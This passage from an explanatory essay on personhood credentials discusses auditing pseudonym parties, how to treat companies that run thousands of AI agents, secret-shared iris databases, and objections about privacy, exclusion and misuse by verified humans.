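Pseudonym parties are easier to audit because anyone present can count heads. But organisers in a distant town could invent a whole event and fake the video. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from one town to observe the party in another. Corrupt organisers would then have to bribe or threaten nearly every stranger who turned up. Having several issuers also helps, since a website can stop accepting credentials from one it no longer trusts.

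### Companies with thousands of agents

A limit on agents per person fits companies badly. A delivery firm with 200 employees might run 5,000 agents, each negotiating with a different customer. If a marketplace allowed ten agents per person, the whole staff could vouch for only 2,000 of them. Employees would also use up their personal allowances on their employer's agents, and when an employee left, the firm would have to find new sponsors for the agents that person had vouched for.

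It makes more sense to treat the company as the principal. The marketplace could let the company run all 5,000 agents but show that they have a common owner, and give them a single vote when agents rate a supplier. Customers could then see that 30 recommendations came from one firm. This requires the marketplace to know which companies are really separate. The New Jersey ring set up dozens of sham companies, so the marketplace would have to find out who owns each one, using names and company records instead of anonymous tags.

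Whether anyone can enforce such a rule depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. A company can count its own agents from its records. A marketplace can admit only agents whose owners are disclosed. On the open internet, each website can set a rule for its own visitors, but nobody can make every operator declare its agents.

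### Objections about privacy

People can't replace their irises the way they can replace a lost password. Ford argues that checking for duplicates requires a database that a computer can search for anyone's biometrics, and that thieves and governments will want that database.

World responds by splitting the data. Suppose one digit of a record is 7. A program can pick a random digit, say 9, and send it to one computer, then send 8 to another, because 9 + 8 ends in 7. Neither digit reveals anything by itself, so a thief who breaks into one computer gets nothing useful. Together, the computers can still compare the hidden record with a newcomer's without reassembling it.

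This protects against theft better than against misuse. The organisations that run the computers could rebuild the records if they worked together. Even if they don't, the search has to reveal whether an iris is already enrolled, so a government that could force the network to run searches might find out whether a particular prisoner had ever signed up. Paying people for scans raises a separate worry, since a person who badly needs the money may not feel free to refuse.

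Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials should be compared with what websites might otherwise demand. A platform that can't distinguish people from bots may ask everyone for a passport. With a credential, a dissident wrongly flagged as a bot could prove that she is human without giving her name. That is an advantage as long as she trusts the issuer. If the only issuer is the government she criticises, it could refuse her a credential. She may also stay silent because she doesn't believe a promise of anonymity that depends on mathematics she can't check.

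Ford adds that people have a right to keep different sides of their lives separate. A teacher may want one account for her pupils' parents and another for a support group. He objects to schemes in which friends vouch that someone has no other identity, because friends can't know this and shouldn't have to spy on one another. He proposes letting people have as many accounts as they want but counting all of one person's accounts as a single vote or "like".

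### Objections about exclusion

According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. An issuer that relies on passports would leave out many of them. An issuer that relies on biometrics could include some of them, but iris scans exclude people who live far from an Orb or have lost their eyes, and fingerprint scans can exclude people whose prints have been worn away by manual work.

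Adler and colleagues reply that different issuers can serve different people, and that websites can keep the credential optional by using it only for extra features. Tinder, for example, gives verified users a badge. But an optional credential can become a requirement without anyone deciding that it should. Once most honest users have a badge, people begin to wonder why the others don't. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit for agents, because operators with something to hide will stand out, but the same suspicion would fall on a refugee who can't get a credential.

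Limiting each person to one account also makes mistakes more serious. Today, someone banned from a website by mistake can often return with a new email address. If the website requires a personhood credential, she can't, so it should give her clear rules and a way to appeal.

### What a verified human can still do

Limiting each person to one credential doesn't stop that person from lying. The operators of the invented journalist Ervin B. Hoskins were presumably human, and seven of them with seven credentials could have run the same seven invented journalists. A person can also open one verified account and let an AI agent write everything posted from it. Adler and colleagues note that a swindler could do this on a dating site with a single profile. He would reach fewer victims than with 100 profiles, but they might trust him more because of the verification badge.

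A holder can also still pose as someone else, such as a celebrity, because the credential doesn't contain a name or a face. But the website can ban an impersonator and recognise his tag if he comes back. The threat of losing access may deter some people, particularly on websites they use every day.

A ban doesn't help someone who has already lost money. If an agent backed by an anonymous human takes 50,000 dollars and disappears, the victim has only a tag, which doesn't identify anyone to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding a principal liable in court depends on identifying that principal, which their credential deliberately doesn't do. For a payment of that size, a seller or bank would still need to know the person's name or hold a deposit large enough to cover the loss.
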